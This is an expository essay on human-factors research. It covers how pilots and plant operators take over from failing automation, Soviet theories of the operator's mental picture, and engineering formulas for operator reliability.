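It therefore matters which part of the work an operator keeps. A pilot who has to work out the next movement needs to know what the aircraft is doing, but a pilot can copy a command without knowing this. The principle that operators must stay active fits the evidence better if "active" means doing work that requires understanding the process. By that definition, the operators of some semi-automatic systems are not active, even though they carry out every control action.

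### American pilots and failed autopilots

Two American experiments are much better documented. Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, studied autopilot failures for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They used a simulator with no motion, set up as a Piper Malibu, a small single-engine aircraft. The first experiment had 29 pilots and the second had 24, including some from the first. All had experience with autopilots and were qualified to fly on instruments.

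Beringer and Harris told the pilots the study was about routine autopilot use. After a half-hour practice flight, each pilot flew a circuit between two layers of cloud, using the autopilot as much as possible. They also had to talk to air traffic control and look out for other aircraft. Something failed every 13 to 15 minutes. The second experiment used the following failures.

| Failure | Median time to first reaction or diagnosis | Median time to the decisive step |
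|---|---|---|
| Aircraft rolls rapidly, at 12–15 degrees a second | 3.1 seconds | 3.1 seconds, to disconnect the autopilot |
| Nose drops slowly, at 0.2 degrees a second | 12.5 seconds | 15.4 seconds, to disconnect the autopilot |
| Attitude indicator drifts, and the autopilot follows it into a bank | 34.8 seconds | 39.6 seconds, to identify the failed instrument |
| Pitch trim runs away, forcing the nose down | 6.1 seconds | 16.1 seconds, to pull the circuit breaker |

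Some pilots were much slower than the medians suggest. One needed 263 seconds to recognise the general problem with the attitude indicator. In the first experiment, three pilots never diagnosed a slow pitch failure and flew by hand against an autopilot that was still running.

These results support the Soviet finding that people can take a long time to notice a subtle failure, but they also show that the delay depends heavily on the type of failure. Pilots on autopilot took about 11 times as long to recognise the drifting indicator as to react to the rapid roll. That difference is as large as the roughly tenfold one the Soviet experimenters reported between automatic and manual control. If they used different deviations in the two modes, or counted only certain ones, that could explain some of the difference they found.

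The American pilots did not always follow the Soviet order of steps, either. When the indicator drifted, they generally leveled the aircraft before they had finished working out what was wrong, helped by a faint horizon between the clouds. An operator who can see a safe state may be able to return to it before searching for the fault.

Some of the delay was deliberate. At one point in the first experiment, the autopilot rolled the aircraft past the angle it was meant to hold. Eighteen pilots disconnected it without trying anything else and took 5.9 seconds on average. Another ten overrode it by hand while it was still running and took 26.3 seconds. Several pilots said they preferred to fly through a mild failure while they diagnosed it. Beringer and Harris add that some employers encourage this, and that a pilot who owns the aircraft may want to gather information for the repair technician.

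During a slower roll failure, the pilots who overrode the autopilot reported nearly twice as much recent training and simulated instrument flying as those who disconnected it at once, so inexperience does not explain the choice. They included four of the five FAA pilots in the experiment. An alert pilot with a questionable plan can therefore disconnect late, and the disconnection time alone is not enough to judge whether a pilot has lost readiness.

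The runaway trim was the most dangerous failure. Trim is a small adjustment to the tail that saves the pilot from constantly pushing or pulling on the controls. When the trim motor ran away, the autopilot at first hid the problem by holding the nose up. Eventually it could no longer do so, and the nose went down. Disconnecting the autopilot did not fix the fault. The pilot had to hold down the disconnect switch to interrupt the motor and then pull the trim's circuit breaker.

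Thirteen of the 24 pilots did not recover before the simulator stopped, which it did when the aircraft was about to hit the ground or was flying too fast. Three-quarters of the pilots had reacted within ten seconds, but they also needed to know what to do next. A warning tone made no visible difference, since seven of the 13 who failed had it and six did not. Beringer and Harris copied a type of autopilot that, in reality, disconnects itself when the trim runs away, so their simulation was a worst case.

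Long habituation to automatic flight probably does not explain these failures. Nearly two-thirds of the pilots in the second experiment had last used an autopilot more than six months earlier, and the median pilot's last autopilot training was three years earlier. The pilots may have been well practiced at flying by hand, but that would not have taught them about the circuit breaker.

Beringer and Harris had no comparison group that flew by hand, so their experiments cannot show whether more active pilots would have done better. They do show that regulators had been optimistic about how quickly pilots take over. FAA test practice allowed four seconds, one to notice an obvious failure and three to respond. Even the pilots who disconnected the autopilot at once in the first experiment took longer than four seconds on average. When the failure was a rapid roll, the median pilot responded within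 four seconds, but an aircraft rolling at 15 degrees a second reaches a 60-degree bank in that time.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the best-known Western version of the argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She pointed out that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, and then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator's remaining work is mostly to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching because they cannot keep their attention for long on a display where almost nothing happens, and watching gives them no practice at taking over.

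Bainbridge separated problems that the Soviet account tends to treat as one. Operators lose manual skill over months without practice and forget knowledge they seldom use, but they can lose track of the current state of the process within minutes. She noted that operators in manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from a failed automatic system has no such time to prepare.

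Each problem needs its own remedy. A short period of manual control on every shift, which Bainbridge suggested, can preserve skill. But an operator who took manual control at nine in the morning will not know from that what is happening at three in the afternoon. To know that, the operator must stay involved throughout the shift or have a display that lets them catch up quickly. The active operator principle is mainly a remedy for losing track of what is happening, while the American pilots with the runaway trim seem to have lacked knowledge.

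She also warned that an automatic system can hide a failure by correcting for it until it no longer can. The autopilot did this with the runaway trim, and something similar happened on a real flight in 1985, when a Boeing 747 on autopilot over the Pacific lost power in one engine. While the crew attended to the engine, the aircraft rolled out of control and fell about 30,000 feet before they recovered. A pilot flying by hand would have felt the growing force needed to keep the wings level. Because the autopilot hides this information, there is a good argument for keeping operators active even if they would never become bored or lazy.

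Bainbridge argues from existing research and industrial experience, not from a new experiment comparing active and passive operators. Her argument makes the Soviet mechanism more plausible but doesn't show how large the effect is. She also saw that an operator who takes over has to deal with something unusual, and so needs more skill than average and less other work. A designer who keeps operators permanently busy may meet the need for skill but leave them with too much other work.

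### What constant activity costs

Soviet researchers studied how fatigue affects the errors of people who control a process all day. M. V. Frolov and two colleagues had people identify digits through visual interference for many hours over many days. An abstract in JPRS's *USSR Report Biomedical and Behavioral Sciences* (1981) reports, without giving error rates, that missed signals, false alarms and confusions each changed differently as fatigue grew, and that the changes also depended on the instructions given beforehand.

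This evidence counts against passive monitoring as well as active control. Recognising digits on a screen is closer to watching than to flying, and people tire of watching too. To show that activity does more harm than good, a researcher would have to compare tired controllers with tired monitors when automation fails.

Activity also uses up attention. A. A. Oboznov showed this with 24 pilots in a single-seat simulator in a 1979 study, which JPRS translated in the same volume. Each pilot flew level at a set height. Oboznov then covered the instruments with a curtain, changed the aircraft's position and uncovered them. The pilot had to return to level flight by hand as fast as possible, while a camera recorded where the pilot looked.

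The pilots made their first correction to the bank after only 1.5 seconds on average. But over 312 trials they spent 80% of their viewing time on the artificial horizon and 3% on the altimeter. In 40% of the trials they lost more than 1,000 metres. Some never checked the altimeter at all, and a few kept working the controls for 8 to 10 seconds after the simulated height had reached zero.

The pilots' behaviour depended more on the height they expected than on their actual height. Oboznov sometimes changed the height behind the curtain, from 1,500 metres to 5,500 or the reverse. Pilots who had started low checked the altimeter in 86% of trials, and those who had started high checked it in about 73%. The actual height made almost no difference. One pilot who had started low glanced at a reading of more than 5,000 metres, took it for about 500, and reported that he was ejecting.

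These pilots were alert, flying by hand, and knew trouble was coming, but they missed the one reading that could have saved them because they were concentrating on levelling the aircraft. The experiment shows that activity keeps attention on whatever the current goal requires and can draw it away from everything else. It is not quite a fair test of the active operator principle, though, because the curtain stopped the pilots from following the height as it changed.

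These drawbacks partly support Golikov's plan to automate planned situations and save the operator's effort for unforeseen ones. He meant the plan for complexes such as space stations. For simpler systems such as spacecraft navigation, he accepted automatic modes in normal conditions only if they were short enough for the operator to stay active. That condition brings him much closer to the view of Zavalova and her colleagues, though he did not specify how long an automatic mode could last.

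Golikov has a point about practice. A cosmonaut who steers through a hundred normal dockings learns how they feel, which helps in recognising an abnormal one, but this practice does little to prepare them for a fault that no designer foresaw. The crew might use those hours better by studying faults or working through simulated emergencies.

Golikov's plan assumes that operators will use their free time to stay ready, but the Soviet flights suggest that many would not. The autopilot freed those pilots from following needles, which gave them time to read every instrument and build a full picture of the flight. Many did not, because none of their tasks depended on it. Golikov's operators would need demanding work that depends on the current state of the station, such as predicting how it will behave and checking the prediction. He describes no trial in which operators with such work took over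 better than operators who had kept part of the control.

### Can training replace activity?

Zavalova and her colleagues believed that training and better equipment could preserve a pilot's mental picture of the flight under automatic control. Pilots who were warned that a faulty director could mislead them did not believe they would make such a "stupid" mistake with all the other instruments in front of them. They began to compare the director with the other instruments only after they had made the mistake themselves. The psychologists therefore recommended exposing pilots to these failures and making the comparison a conscious habit.

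If this works, an operator can stay ready without constantly steering, and the strong form of the active operator principle is stricter than necessary. Some American evidence supports this. In Beringer and Harris's first experiment, pilots who had recently experienced an autopilot failure tended to respond faster to three of the four malfunctions, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.54. Better general training could also explain this result, because better-trained pilots may have met more failures, in simulators or in the air.

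The second experiment was less encouraging. Some of its pilots had gone through four failures in the same simulator nine months earlier, but Beringer and Harris found no reliable difference between them and the newcomers. The groups were small and most of the failures were new to the returning pilots, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit. Still, a single afternoon of failures gave no clear benefit nine months later, so anyone who relies on training in place of activity should plan to repeat it.

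## What picture of the process does an operator need?

Zavalova and her colleagues blamed late takeovers on pilots who had stopped keeping up a full mental picture of the flight. A designer who wants to help such pilots has to know what belongs in the picture. Dmitri Oshanin, a Soviet psychologist who studied the question for many years, thought that a good working picture leaves out most of the process and distorts the rest.

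### Oshanin's operative image

Oshanin left Russia with his parents in 1920, studied the cello with Pablo Casals in Paris and took a doctorate at the Sorbonne. When he returned in 1955, the authorities assigned him to a meat and dairy farm in the Rostov region. According to the biographical collection *Outstanding Psychologists of Moscow*, local officials saw no point in using a scholar for farm work and sent him to Moscow. There he set up one of the country's first laboratories of engineering psychology. He moved to France in 1975 and died three years later. French ergonomists have done much to keep his work known abroad.

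Teiger (2013), in *Apresentação esquemática do conceito de representação em ergonomia*, repeats a story Oshanin liked to tell about where his idea came from. He noticed that the tracks people had trodden across a snow-covered Moscow square had nothing to do with the geometric paths the architect had drawn. The walkers were guided by a picture of how to get across the square rather than by the architect's plan of it.

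Oshanin called the walkers' kind of picture an operative image. A person forms it while acting on an object, and it suits only that action. Its opposite, the cognitive image, includes every property of the object that a person can discover, and is better the more complete it is. An operative image should interfere with the action as little as possible, so it keeps only what is useful for the action, and even less when the person has to respond quickly. It also exaggerates the points that matter most. "A spectator is not a man of action," Oshanin said, because a spectator has too much information.

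The picture an operator needs depends on the goal, even when the equipment stays the same. In one experiment, Oshanin had people control a cyclic process in which incidents occurred at random. They did better when told to stop the process before an incident than when told to stop it once the incident had begun, and they relied on different indicators in the two cases.

At first he thought that one fairly simple image guided each action, but he later concluded that an operator uses a system of images. Suppose the oil pressure in a turbine drops. The operator takes in the signal, works out what it means, compares it with the required pressure and decides what is wrong, then chooses a remedy and prepares the movement. The images of the required pressure and of the plant's layout last through the whole action, while others serve a single stage, such as the diagnosis.

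### Doctors and the thyroid gland

Oshanin asked thyroid specialists to draw or mould the gland while they were diagnosing one of their patients, and compared the results with those of novice doctors who were not specialists. *La didactique professionnelle* (Pastré, Mayen and Vergnaud, 2006) describes the specialists' versions as simplified and badly out of proportion, with some parts much too big and others missing. The enlarged parts were the ones that mattered for the diagnosis, so the distortions revealed how the specialists examined a gland.

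Pastré and colleagues do not say how many doctors took part or what the patients' glands were really like. A diseased thyroid is often swollen or lumpy, so a specialist with sensitive fingers may have reproduced a real swelling that a novice missed. The specialist's model would then be the more accurate one. To check, someone would have to compare each model with the gland itself. Even if the distortions were real, specialists differ from novices in many other ways, so the study can't show that distortion improves diagnosis.

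Weill-Fassina (2013) points out in *A imagem operativa de Dimitri Ochanine em contexto* that Oshanin studied either students or experienced professionals whom he observed only briefly. She suspects that researchers would need to follow people through long training or years of work to see how their pictures of the process develop.

French studies make the general idea more believable. People judged walking routes by what they did along the way rather than by the number of steps. Taxi drivers pictured a district differently depending on whether it belonged to the basic street network they had learned from experience or to a secondary one. Both groups apparently found their way without a mental copy of a map.

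### Diagrams for power stations

A mimic diagram is a large drawing of a plant on a control-room panel, with lamps and instruments placed at the parts they describe. Engineers usually drew it from the plant's technical plans. Oshanin found that operators at thermal power stations used only some of the information in front of them, and that the complete technical diagram hindered them more than it helped.

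He redrew the oil circuit of one station to match the way operators thought about it:

- He separated the eight indicators from the controls, which consisted of eight valves and five motor-driven pumps.
- He put the four main water and oil pumps in one line that an operator could see at once, because operators mostly used these to change the flow.
- He drew the generating set in a striking shape of its own, so that operators could find it quickly on a crowded panel.
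- He joined the outputs of the generating set to the instruments that gave information about them.

The new diagram was partly incorrect as a technical drawing, but Teiger reports that people who used this kind of diagram worked faster and more successfully than those who used the engineer's version. Oshanin told an international congress in Moscow in 1966 that the difference was significant, though he does not seem to have given its size there. Good layout alone might explain the difference, because a panel with related parts grouped together is easier to search, whatever mental image the operator has.

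A sound argument still supports the design rule. Operators cannot see the plant, so they act on their picture of it. If that picture contains only what the task requires, they have to filter out everything else on the panel, which takes time. So the display should support the picture the task calls for rather than reproduce every signal the sensors supply.

Venda, who designed control-room displays for power units before he took up "hybrid intelligence", contributed a chapter to a collection that Oshanin edited. He wanted designers to combine engineering methods, such as mathematical description and simulation of the plant, with methods from psychology and industrial design. For a mimic diagram, for example, an engineer can say which valve feeds which pump, but only a study of the operators can show which pumps belong together in their work. Venda later extended this approach to individual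 operators by planning a computer that would adapt its advice to each one, since two operators may picture the process differently.

Smolyan writes that the recommendations on displays in Zinchenko and Panin's 1970 paper became the basis for many state and industry standards. A standard can fix the size of a symbol or the brightness of a lamp for every control room, but the operator's picture of the process depends on the job. Teiger notes that control-room operators, maintenance staff and engineers at one plant picture the same equipment differently, and none of their pictures is the best one for everybody.

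### The image of flight

Aviation is a harder test of the rule, because the pilot sits inside the aircraft whose state the instruments show. Zavalova, Lomov and Ponomarenko called the pilot's whole picture, including goals, knowledge of the aircraft and practised movements, the "image of flight". Nosulenko and colleagues describe three parts of this image, which become prominent at different moments.

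| Part | What it draws on | What it does | What automation does to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in space | Memory of flying with the ground in view, general knowledge and the instruments | Keeps the pilot oriented relative to the earth | It has no immediate use, so pilots let it lapse |
| Feeling of the aircraft | Acceleration, vibration, noise and the resistance of the controls | Prompts corrections before the instruments show a deviation | It can disappear on long automatic flights, when the pilot hardly touches the controls |
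| Instrument image | The gap between a reading and its required value | Guides quick and exact corrections | It takes over when the pilot follows a director display |

The parts of an operator's picture can contradict one another. Acceleration can make a pilot feel level in a banked aircraft, and the pilot then has to hold on to the correct picture of the aircraft's position despite what the body feels. But a pilot who ignored all bodily sensation would lose an early warning. A pilot can't judge exact speed or height from the feel of the aircraft, but can use it to decide which instrument to check first.

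Expectation links what pilots feel to what they see on the dials. When pilots move the controls, they expect a certain push in the seat and change on the dials, and they perceive what follows as the result of their action. When the autopilot is flying, the pilot feels the same push without having caused it. This is probably why a display alone cannot restore the feeling of the aircraft, however many readings it shows.

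Pilots also learn to see the earth as still, although the horizon sweeps across the windscreen whenever they bank. Zavalova and her colleagues found that an artificial horizon with a moving horizon line disturbed pilots who had learned this. The instrument was accurate, but pilots had to do extra mental work to turn its picture into their own. This objection has limits, since Western pilots have long flown with moving horizon lines. But two instruments can carry the same information about a bank angle while one fits the pilot's picture better than the other, and measuring that information in bits would not show the difference.

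The researchers relied heavily on interviews, questionnaires and free descriptions for this account. Pilots had a name, "scattered arrows", for the moment when the dials stop making sense and they no longer know what to do or where the aircraft is. They said that when you fly by lining up needles, "you are forgetting that you are flying". Such remarks are good evidence of what pilots notice, but pilots cannot report the parts of their skill they are unaware of.

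The director display, which has two needles for the pilot to centre, makes Oshanin's rule look less safe. It removes everything the pilot does not need for the next movement, so it is an almost perfect operative display for steering, but it also led pilots to forget where the aircraft was. Oboznov's pilots, who levelled the aircraft while the altimeter reading fell, had a similarly efficient picture of the wrong task. A designer who wants to support "the operator's picture" must therefore decide how much of the job it has to cover.

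### Railway dispatchers

A railway dispatcher's picture has to cover the next few hours. Dispatchers direct trains along a stretch of line they cannot see. V. N. Pushkin, who worked in Oshanin's laboratory, studied how dispatchers think, and he and D. N. Zavalishina became known for the concept of operative thinking. In Pushkin's account, a person solves such a practical problem by building a mental model of the situation and using it to plan operations on the real objects.

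Suppose a goods train is running twenty minutes late and an express is catching up with it. The dispatcher can hold the goods train at the next station, where the siding may be too short, or let it run on to the one after, which may delay the express. To choose, the dispatcher has to imagine how the trains will move, see where they conflict and try another arrangement. A useful display would make those future conflicts easy to see, which a display of the trains' current positions does not.

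Later field studies found the same preference for looking ahead in other kinds of work. Teiger reports that operators try to catch an incident before it happens or while it is developing, and that they collect formal and informal warning signs to do so. She adds that highly computerised plants do not always allow this. An alarm that sounds at the limit suits an operator whose job is to react, but it comes too late for one trying to stay away from the limit.

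### Hacker and complete tasks

W. Quaas of East Germany was one of the foreign researchers who worked with Oshanin. Psychologists there built Oshanin's idea into a general theory of work, called action regulation theory. Winfried Hacker of Dresden, its main author, developed it from the early 1970s to explain how people's mental pictures control what they do from moment to moment. In his account, people hold an image of the result they want, compare it with the present state, act and compare again, and they do this on several levels at once.

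At the lowest, sensorimotor level, people control practised movements with little conscious attention, as when an operator eases a valve open. At the perceptual and conceptual level, they recognise a familiar pattern and apply a rule, such as starting the standby pump when the oil pressure falls. At the intellectual level, they analyse problems that no rule fits and make a plan. With practice, work moves down the levels, which frees attention for other tasks.

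Hacker concluded that a good job consists of complete tasks, which include setting goals, planning, carrying out the plan and checking the result. A complete task also draws on more than one level, so that the worker has to think as well as act. Oshanin's laboratory had earlier studied nearly the opposite kind of work, on an assembly line for television sets. A worker's operation there usually took a few seconds and rarely more than several minutes, and the researchers recommended ways to perform these operations more efficiently.

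By Hacker's standard, the pilots in the Soviet flights had incomplete tasks. In director mode, they carried out a plan that the onboard computer had made. On autopilot, they only checked a flight they had not planned. Incomplete tasks matter here because an operative image gets poorer when a person seldom uses it in action. To plan a change in a power station's output, an operator has to predict what the plant will do, and will then notice if it does something else. An operator who only checks the dials has no prediction of their own to compare them with.

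Hacker's rule therefore suggests a different remedy from the active operator principle. An operator could plan the change, let the automatic system carry it out and then check the result. That would maintain the operator's picture of the plant, but not the hand skills or the feeling of the machine. Researchers could test this by staging the same failures for operators who plan and check, operators who steer and operators who only watch.

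Hacker and his allies became part of the international mainstream. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Ergonomics* includes his article on mental workload and one on work organisation by Eberhard Ulich and Gudela Grote, who worked in Switzerland. Their influence is a fair sign that other specialists found the ideas useful in designing jobs, but it is weak evidence that giving operators complete tasks improves takeovers.

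### When the situation is new

A picture that suits a routine task can mislead when the task changes. The path across the snowy square is the best route until workmen dig a trench through it. Specialists whose picture of the thyroid leaves out parts that have never mattered in diagnosis may overlook a disease that starts there. Because the picture has worked well, they have little reason to doubt it.

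Teiger cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, where an indicator showed that the control system had sent a valve the signal to close, and operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The two normally happen together, so a designer who wants a simple panel can easily treat them as one. The difference matters only when a valve sticks. French analysts called this type of error "diabolical" because the people who make it persist in it, and their later reasoning can be logical.

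Zavalova and her colleagues recognised the problem. They thought a pilot in an emergency cannot simply adapt an existing operative image and so has to guess and check. They also found that pilots need different kinds of picture for different failures. Engine failures can resemble one another, so pilots need a broad picture that lets them notice small differences and consider several explanations. In an autopilot failure they need one clear picture, because they can grasp the situation fully. In other cases they have to work from the whole image of flight. Practice with one type of failure may therefore do little to prepare pilots for the others.

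Soviet psychologists held that operators need more knowledge than the routine task requires. They called this wider knowledge the "conceptual model", a term borrowed from the British psychologist A. T. Welford. It changes slowly and includes much that an operator does not need at a given moment, such as how the equipment behaves and what might go wrong. The operator draws on it to form an operative image for the task at hand. Pilots who learned on manually controlled aircraft acquired most of this knowledge without special effort. Nosulenko and colleagues warn that pilots who start their careers on automated aircraft will have to build it deliberately in training.

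Displays need a similar reserve. A panel can show the simplified diagram by default and keep the full technical one available, which would also partly meet Golikov's demand that operators have all the data in an unforeseen situation. But an operator with a wrong picture does not know to look at the full diagram. The simple display must therefore include the readings that could prove the usual picture wrong, such as the actual position of a valve, even if operators don't normally need them. Designers can choose such readings for the failures they foresee. For other failures, it may help to have someone in the room who pictures the plant differently, such as a maintenance engineer.

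## How was an operator's reliability defined and calculated?

An operator who understands the plant can still turn the wrong valve, and designers wanted to know how likely that was. Soviet researchers defined operator reliability in two ways. Psychologists such as Vladimir Nebylitsyn treated it as a lasting ability that some people have more of than others, and tested people for it. Engineers such as Anatoly Gubinsky treated it as a probability, and calculated it from the order of actions and checks in a task. An employer can act on the first view by choosing operators more carefully and on the second by adding a check.

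### Nebylitsyn's reliable person

Nebylitsyn belonged to the Moscow school of Boris Teplov, which studied inborn differences between nervous systems. In 1964 he defined reliability as the ability to maintain the required quality of work when conditions get harder. By this definition, even a long record of good work in easy conditions is weak evidence that an operator is reliable.

Kotik lists Nebylitsyn's three groups of influences on reliability: how well the equipment suits the task, how well trained the operator is, and the operator's personal characteristics, including health, nervous system and character. Nebylitsyn therefore did not blame every error on the operator. But he specialised in individual differences, and he divided a person's reliability into components that a psychologist could test separately.

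| Component | What it means |
|---|---|
| Long-term endurance | Staying accurate for hours, including hours of waiting for a rare signal |
| Endurance under overload | Acting correctly when an emergency demands a lot of work in a short time |
| Resistance to interference | Picking out the right signal among similar ones |
| Steadiness of attention | Seldom losing concentration without an outside cause |
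| Reaction to the unexpected | Recovering quickly from a surprise and noticing other signals again |
| Switching | Moving to a new task without carrying over habits from the last one |
| Resistance to surroundings | Working normally in heat, noise or unusual air pressure |

Fyodor Gorbov devised a test of resistance to interference. According to a note in the *National Psychological Journal* (2011), he ran the laboratory where pilots selected for the first cosmonaut group had their psychological examination. His test used a table of 49 black and red numbers in random positions. People had to count the black numbers upwards and the red ones downwards, alternating between the two and pointing to each number. In the middle, where the two counts come close together, they slowed down and made more mistakes, and the electrical activity of their brains increased.

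Spoken interference slowed people down further. They tried to shut it out by talking louder or more quietly, or by drawing out each number to fill the pauses. A hint helped if it came while they were still working out an answer, but a later hint could stop them altogether. Designers of machines that give advice therefore need to consider its timing.

Kotik also describes American experiments in which people received information faster than they could handle it. They skipped some signals, misread others, answered late, responded only to certain kinds of signal and finally gave up. The main sign of overload was lost information rather than a rise in mistakes. A supervisor who counts only wrong actions could therefore miss an operator's overload.

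### Strong and weak nervous systems

Nebylitsyn explained several of these components by the "strength" of the nervous system, an idea from the physiologist Ivan Pavlov. A strong nervous system can withstand more intense or longer stimulation before its responses weaken. Pavlov's followers also measured the balance between excitation and inhibition, and "mobility", which is how quickly nervous processes start and stop.

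Nebylitsyn thought long-term endurance depended on the strength of the nervous system. Kotik reports that surprises distracted people with weak nervous systems for longer, and that interference made their thinking much less productive. Some people with strong nervous systems did better under interference. However, weak nervous systems are more sensitive, which could help an operator who has to notice a faint signal on a quiet night, although people with weak nervous systems tire sooner under extreme conditions.

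If these traits are inborn and decide how someone behaves in a crisis, employers should test for them. Konstantin Gurevich studied this in power-station staff. Their shifts are mostly routine, so someone who would panic in an emergency can hold the job for years before anybody finds out. Gurevich came to divide occupations into two kinds. He thought any healthy person could learn to do most jobs acceptably, but that in a few, such as controlling a large power system, some people's nervous systems made them unsuitable however well they were trained.

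Justifying such a strict rule requires evidence from emergencies, and serious ones are rare. Researchers can stage drills, but operators know that a drill will not kill anyone. Justifying the rule also takes more than an average difference between operators with strong and weak nervous systems. An employer would need to count the operators with weak nervous systems who coped well to know how many good people the test would reject.

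Other psychologists thought that people could compensate for their nervous-system traits. Evgeny Klimov studied weavers who each looked after many looms. Those whose nervous processes were slow to change prepared more, so they had fewer urgent problems and could work as well as their quicker colleagues. Ilyin (2001), in the textbook *Differential Psychophysiology*, also rejects dividing nervous-system traits into good and bad. He treats monotonous work and emergencies separately, and argues that predictions should account for how far a person has mastered the job.

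Klimov's weavers compensated by preparing ahead, and an emergency may leave no time for that, so their example doesn't refute Gurevich. But operators can do much of their preparation in training. Kotik recommended getting them used to interference and unexpected signals, and wanted employers to screen for people unsuited to the work. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to give people with strong and weak nervous systems the same thorough training, then compare them in emergencies neither group had practised.

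Employers' interest in these traits outlasted the Soviet Union. In Ukraine, *The Criterion "Strength – Weakness" of the Nervous System* (Korobchanskiy and Grygorian, 2018) still used nervous-system strength as a measure of fitness for hazardous work, comparing it with an optimal value taken from the Polish psychologist Jan Strelau.

### The operator as a part that can fail

Engineers already had a theory of reliability for equipment. If a part fails at a constant average rate λ, the chance that it works for a time t without failing is e^(−λt). A part that fails once in 1,000 hours on average has a 95% chance of lasting 50 hours. If a system needs all its parts to work, and they fail independently, its reliability is the product of their reliabilities. A. M. Polovko and Gubinsky drew a diagram of parallels between devices and people so that engineers could apply some of these measures to operators.

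Calculating an operator's reliability first required a definition of failure. Kotik found it more useful to count any action that takes the process outside its permitted limits than to count cases of an operator falling asleep, fainting or dying. He also wanted to grade failures by their consequences. An airport controller who hears that "something has failed" on an aircraft learns very little, because it could be the rudder or the coffee machine. Kotik gave each part of an aircraft separate probabilities that its failure would endanger the flight, cancel it, make the aircraft less ready to fly or just require a repair.

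The constant rate describes people poorly. It implies that a part that has worked for ten hours is as good as new, which is not true of an operator at the end of a night shift. Kotik noticed that people and equipment go through similar phases: a settling-in period with many faults, a long steady period, and then wear or fatigue. The simple formula suits only the steady period.

Kotik cites American research on air traffic controllers that indicates how long these phases last. Controllers watching six aircraft needed about five minutes to settle in. If another aircraft arrived every hour, they worked at their best for three and a half to four hours. A replacement who listened in for ten minutes before taking over settled in a quarter faster. One who listened for six minutes and then worked alongside the first controller for four settled in twice as fast. Researchers still study the effect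 of how long and how intense the workload is, as in *The Probability of Erroneous Actions by Nuclear Power Plant Operating Personnel* (Chernetskaya, Leonova and colleagues, 2026).

The theory also made people look like inferior machines. In one of Kotik's examples, a device has two parts with reliabilities of 0.99 and 0.8, so it works with a probability of 0.792. Adding a spare for the weaker part, and an operator with a reliability of 0.9 to switch to it, raises the probability to 0.855. Replacing the operator with an automatic switch with a reliability of 0.99 raises it to about 0.94, so the calculation clearly supports removing the operator.

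### Kotik's warning light

Kotik, however, knew that pilots usually notice equipment failures in flight and keep them from becoming dangerous. He therefore wrote a formula that accounts for the operator's ability to compensate for failures. In a simple case, the system works with probability r(1 − qm), where r is the operator's own reliability, q is the chance that an instrument fails and m is the chance that the operator misses the failure.

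Kotik applied this formula to steering an aircraft's bank by hand. He assumed a reliability of 0.8 for the artificial horizon and 0.999 for the pilot, which gives the system a reliability of 0.799 if the pilot never makes up for a failed horizon. In the flight tests he used, the probability that pilots caught a less obvious failure in time was only 0.308. If half of all horizon failures are obvious and pilots catch all of those, they miss about 35% of the total. The formula then gives a system reliability of 0.930, although Kotik printed 0.928.

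Kotik next fitted a light that came on when the main and reserve horizons disagreed by more than 5 degrees. Pilots still had to work out which instrument was wrong, but they did so in every trial, within 1.5 to 7 seconds. He calculated that the light raised the system's reliability to 0.999.

The pilot's own reliability was 0.999 throughout, so all the improvement came from the light. This is good evidence that a designer can make a system more reliable without finding better people. The exact figures are less certain. If there were only 13 flights, four successes would give 0.308, and the third decimal place would mean nothing. A perfect record with the light doesn't establish a probability of 1 either, because pilots who missed one failure in ten would still catch 20 in a row about one time in eight.

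### Gubinsky's networks

Gubinsky extended this kind of calculation to whole procedures. He drew a task as a functional network, a diagram of everything that the person and the machine do and the order in which they do it. Lavrov, Siryk and colleagues (2021), in *The Methodology of Managed Functional Networks for Organizing Effective and Adaptive Human-Machine Dialogue*, who dedicated their paper to him, list the most common elements:

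- **A work operation**, which they draw as a rectangle, does part of the job, such as entering a valve setting. It has a probability of being right.
- **A check**, which they draw as a circle, accepts or rejects the result. It has one probability of accepting a right result and another of catching a wrong one.
- **A choice**, which they draw as a rectangle with several exits, decides which branch of the task comes next.

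Each element also has an average duration and a variance, so the method can estimate whether the operator will finish in time.

An analyst looks for standard patterns in the network and replaces each with a single equivalent operation. For example, three operations in a row, each done correctly 99% of the time, become one operation that is done correctly 97% of the time and whose average duration is the sum of the three. The analyst repeats this until only one operation is left, which gives the probability of doing the whole task correctly and its average duration.

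Reliability is harder to calculate for a repeated step than for a sequence of steps. Suppose an operator enters a valve setting, a colleague checks it, and the operator re-enters it until the colleague accepts it. Let p be the chance that an entry is right, a the chance that the colleague accepts a right entry, and d the chance that the colleague catches a wrong one. Lavrov et al. write these as B₁, K₁₁ and K₀₀. Each round has four possible outcomes, shown here for p = 0.9, a = 0.98 and d = 0.8.

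| Outcome | Probability | Value | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | pa | 0.882 | The task ends correctly |
| Right but rejected | p(1 − a) | 0.018 | The operator repeats it |
| Wrong but accepted | (1 − p)(1 − d) | 0.020 | The task ends in error |
| Wrong and caught | (1 − p)d | 0.080 | The operator repeats it |

The chance of a repeat, R, is the sum of the second and fourth rows, or 0.098. The task can end correctly in the first round, with probability pa, or in the second, with probability R × pa, or in the third, with probability R² × pa, and so on. The sum of this series is pa/(1 − R). Since the four outcomes add up to 1, 1 − R is the chance that the task ends in a given round, correctly or not. The probability that the final result is right is therefore:

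pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − d))

With these values it is 0.882/0.902, or about 0.978, so the check reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.2%. If the checker stops paying attention and catches only 30% of wrong entries, d falls to 0.3 and the result is 0.882/0.952, or about 0.926. The error rate is then 7.4%, more than three times as high, although the written procedure is the same.

The average number of rounds is 1/(1 − R), which is 1.11 with the attentive checker and 1.05 with the inattentive one, so a manager who measures only speed would prefer the inattentive checker.

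The formula also shows that a check helps only if the checker accepts right results more often than wrong ones. Before the check, the odds of a right result to a wrong one are p to 1 − p, or 9 to 1 in this example. The check multiplies these odds by a/(1 − d), which is 4.9 for the attentive checker and 1.4 for the inattentive one. Someone who accepts everything has a = 1 and d = 0, so the odds stay at 9 to 1. Rejecting right results mainly adds time. If a falls to 0.7 while d stays at 0.8, the final result is still right 97% of the time, but the average number of rounds rises to 1.54.

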